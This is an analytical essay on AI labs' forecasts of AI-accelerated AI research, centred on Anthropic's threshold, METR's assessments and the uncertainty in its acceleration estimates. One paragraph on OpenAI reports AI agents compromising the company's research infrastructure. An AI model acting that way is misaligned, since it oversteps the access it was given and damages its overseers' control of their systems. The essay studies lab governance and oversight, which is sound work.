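It is sensible to take expectations into account, because by the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind the improvement is already finished, and safeguards triggered by those scores will be late. But Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so nothing that happens in 2027 could clearly prove the decision wrong.

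The legal safe harbour for company forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to leave out dates. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan in the filing, so an announcement that research is speeding up may attract investors as well as warn the public.

### What Anthropic published and what it wrote privately

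Anthropic also prepared a confidential version of its August risk report, which METR read. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In the confidential version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which the public version omitted.

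METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than 2", which could equally describe 1.1. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed by 15 July.

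The difference between the two versions doesn't look like deception, because most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic published the more likely answer but left out how close the call was. Sceptics of a forecasting duty expect companies to omit this kind of uncertainty, and outsiders learned of this omission only because an independent reader had seen both versions.

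Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists an updated threshold for AI-driven research among the changes since the previous report. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Improving a poor definition is reasonable, but a forecast made in February would have been about a different event. A lab that changes a threshold should report whether its models would have crossed the old one.

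### How far the evidence can settle the question

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

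Their main public evidence was an index combining many benchmark results, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. Whether a forecast that progress would "double" came true could therefore depend on a statistical choice made afterwards.

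News coverage can also omit much of the uncertainty in a careful estimate. AP (2026) summarized the report by writing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A lab that publishes a wide range should expect many readers to see only the middle of it.

The evaluators also had to judge the cause, since Anthropic's threshold requires that AI could plausibly account for much of the acceleration. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure, and the company redacted much of the relevant evidence.

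On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Four days later, Anthropic announced that, based on its expectations, it had met the threshold. The same event could therefore count as observed or only expected, depending on who read the evidence.

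### An earlier warning sign

Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. AI improves because developers use more computing power for training and find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, progress rises with the square root of their speed, so they must work nine times as fast to make methods improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would need to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, rising to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

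This model is very simple, but it gives some idea of what a lab should forecast. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller speed-ups and leaves out the effect of easy ideas running out.

| Researchers' speed | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

In the first row, the change in overall progress is small enough to mistake for noise, so a lab that waited for overall progress to double would learn little. The lab would notice that its researchers' speed had doubled if it forecast and measured that speed. It would need a better measure than informal polls, and could, for example, time the same kinds of project with and without AI each quarter.

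### What a written forecast would have shown

Suppose Anthropic had published this forecast along with its August risk report:

> We give a 60% chance that our capability index will rise at least twice as fast between October 2025 and December 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, using the statistical method described here.

This forecast is invented. If the index ended up rising 1.9 times as fast, the forecast would narrowly fail and get a Brier score of 0.36. Percentiles for the acceleration would be more useful. If the lab had put the 50th percentile at 1.5 and the 90th at 2, a result of 1.9 would show that progress was faster than the lab expected but within the range it had allowed for.

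Such a forecast would let outsiders see whether the November announcement surprised Anthropic, which the published documents don't show. If the company had given a 60% chance in August, the move from "less than a factor of 2" to a met threshold was roughly what it expected. If it had given 5%, either its judgment had been faulty or it had learned something important in the autumn.

Google DeepMind's statements raise a similar problem. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In late November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI was contributing more while other sources of progress contributed less. The lab could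 also have changed its mind. If it had predicted in October how far its internal capability index would rise by the end of the year, outsiders could later have checked which explanation fitted better.

Anthropic makes internal capability forecasts without being required to publish them. METR lists forecasts of a future model's results among the evidence it saw, and Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping competitors. A publication requirement could have let outsiders check the forecasts, especially if Anthropic had to release them once the model was no longer new.

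These forecasts also weaken the claim that writing down predictions is enough to improve a lab's judgment. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. It isn't clear whether the company was making such forecasts at the time. If it was, either the forecasts didn't predict the change or nobody acted on them.

### Whether expectations changed what labs did

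OpenAI's warning about biology in June 2025 is the clearest case of a published expectation followed by safeguards. The company wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, where a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT Agent with the precautions for that level, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. The expectation came before proof, as supporters of forecasting want. But an internal forecast could have had the same effect, and OpenAI may have planned the safeguards before it published anything.

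OpenAI's larger interventions in 2026 were responses to events. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure systems because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) also attributes the pause to an incident and the extra restrictions to evidence about Astra.

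In the week after the August restrictions, Astra's share of the computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. An earlier forecast of Astra's hacking abilities might have given OpenAI time to prepare more high-security computing. It might also have prompted OpenAI to decide in advance whether researchers could use the freed computing power elsewhere, which determined how much the restrictions slowed the whole lab.

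Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold was supposed to lead the company to record its AI development more closely, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and pursue more ambitious security research. These are plans for the company itself, and Anthropic has said that it can't commit to following, on its own, the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. When it announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

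Twenty days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The decision went further than some close observers expected. Mowshowitz, for example, had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its competitors did too.

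The delay is the best evidence from 2026 that a lab changed its schedule because of what it expected, but it doesn't show that a written forecast caused the change. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before the company announced that it had met its threshold, and METR's findings and pressure from staff may have mattered more. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know what was in Anthropic's internal forecasts, who read them, and whether the training date changed when the forecasts changed.
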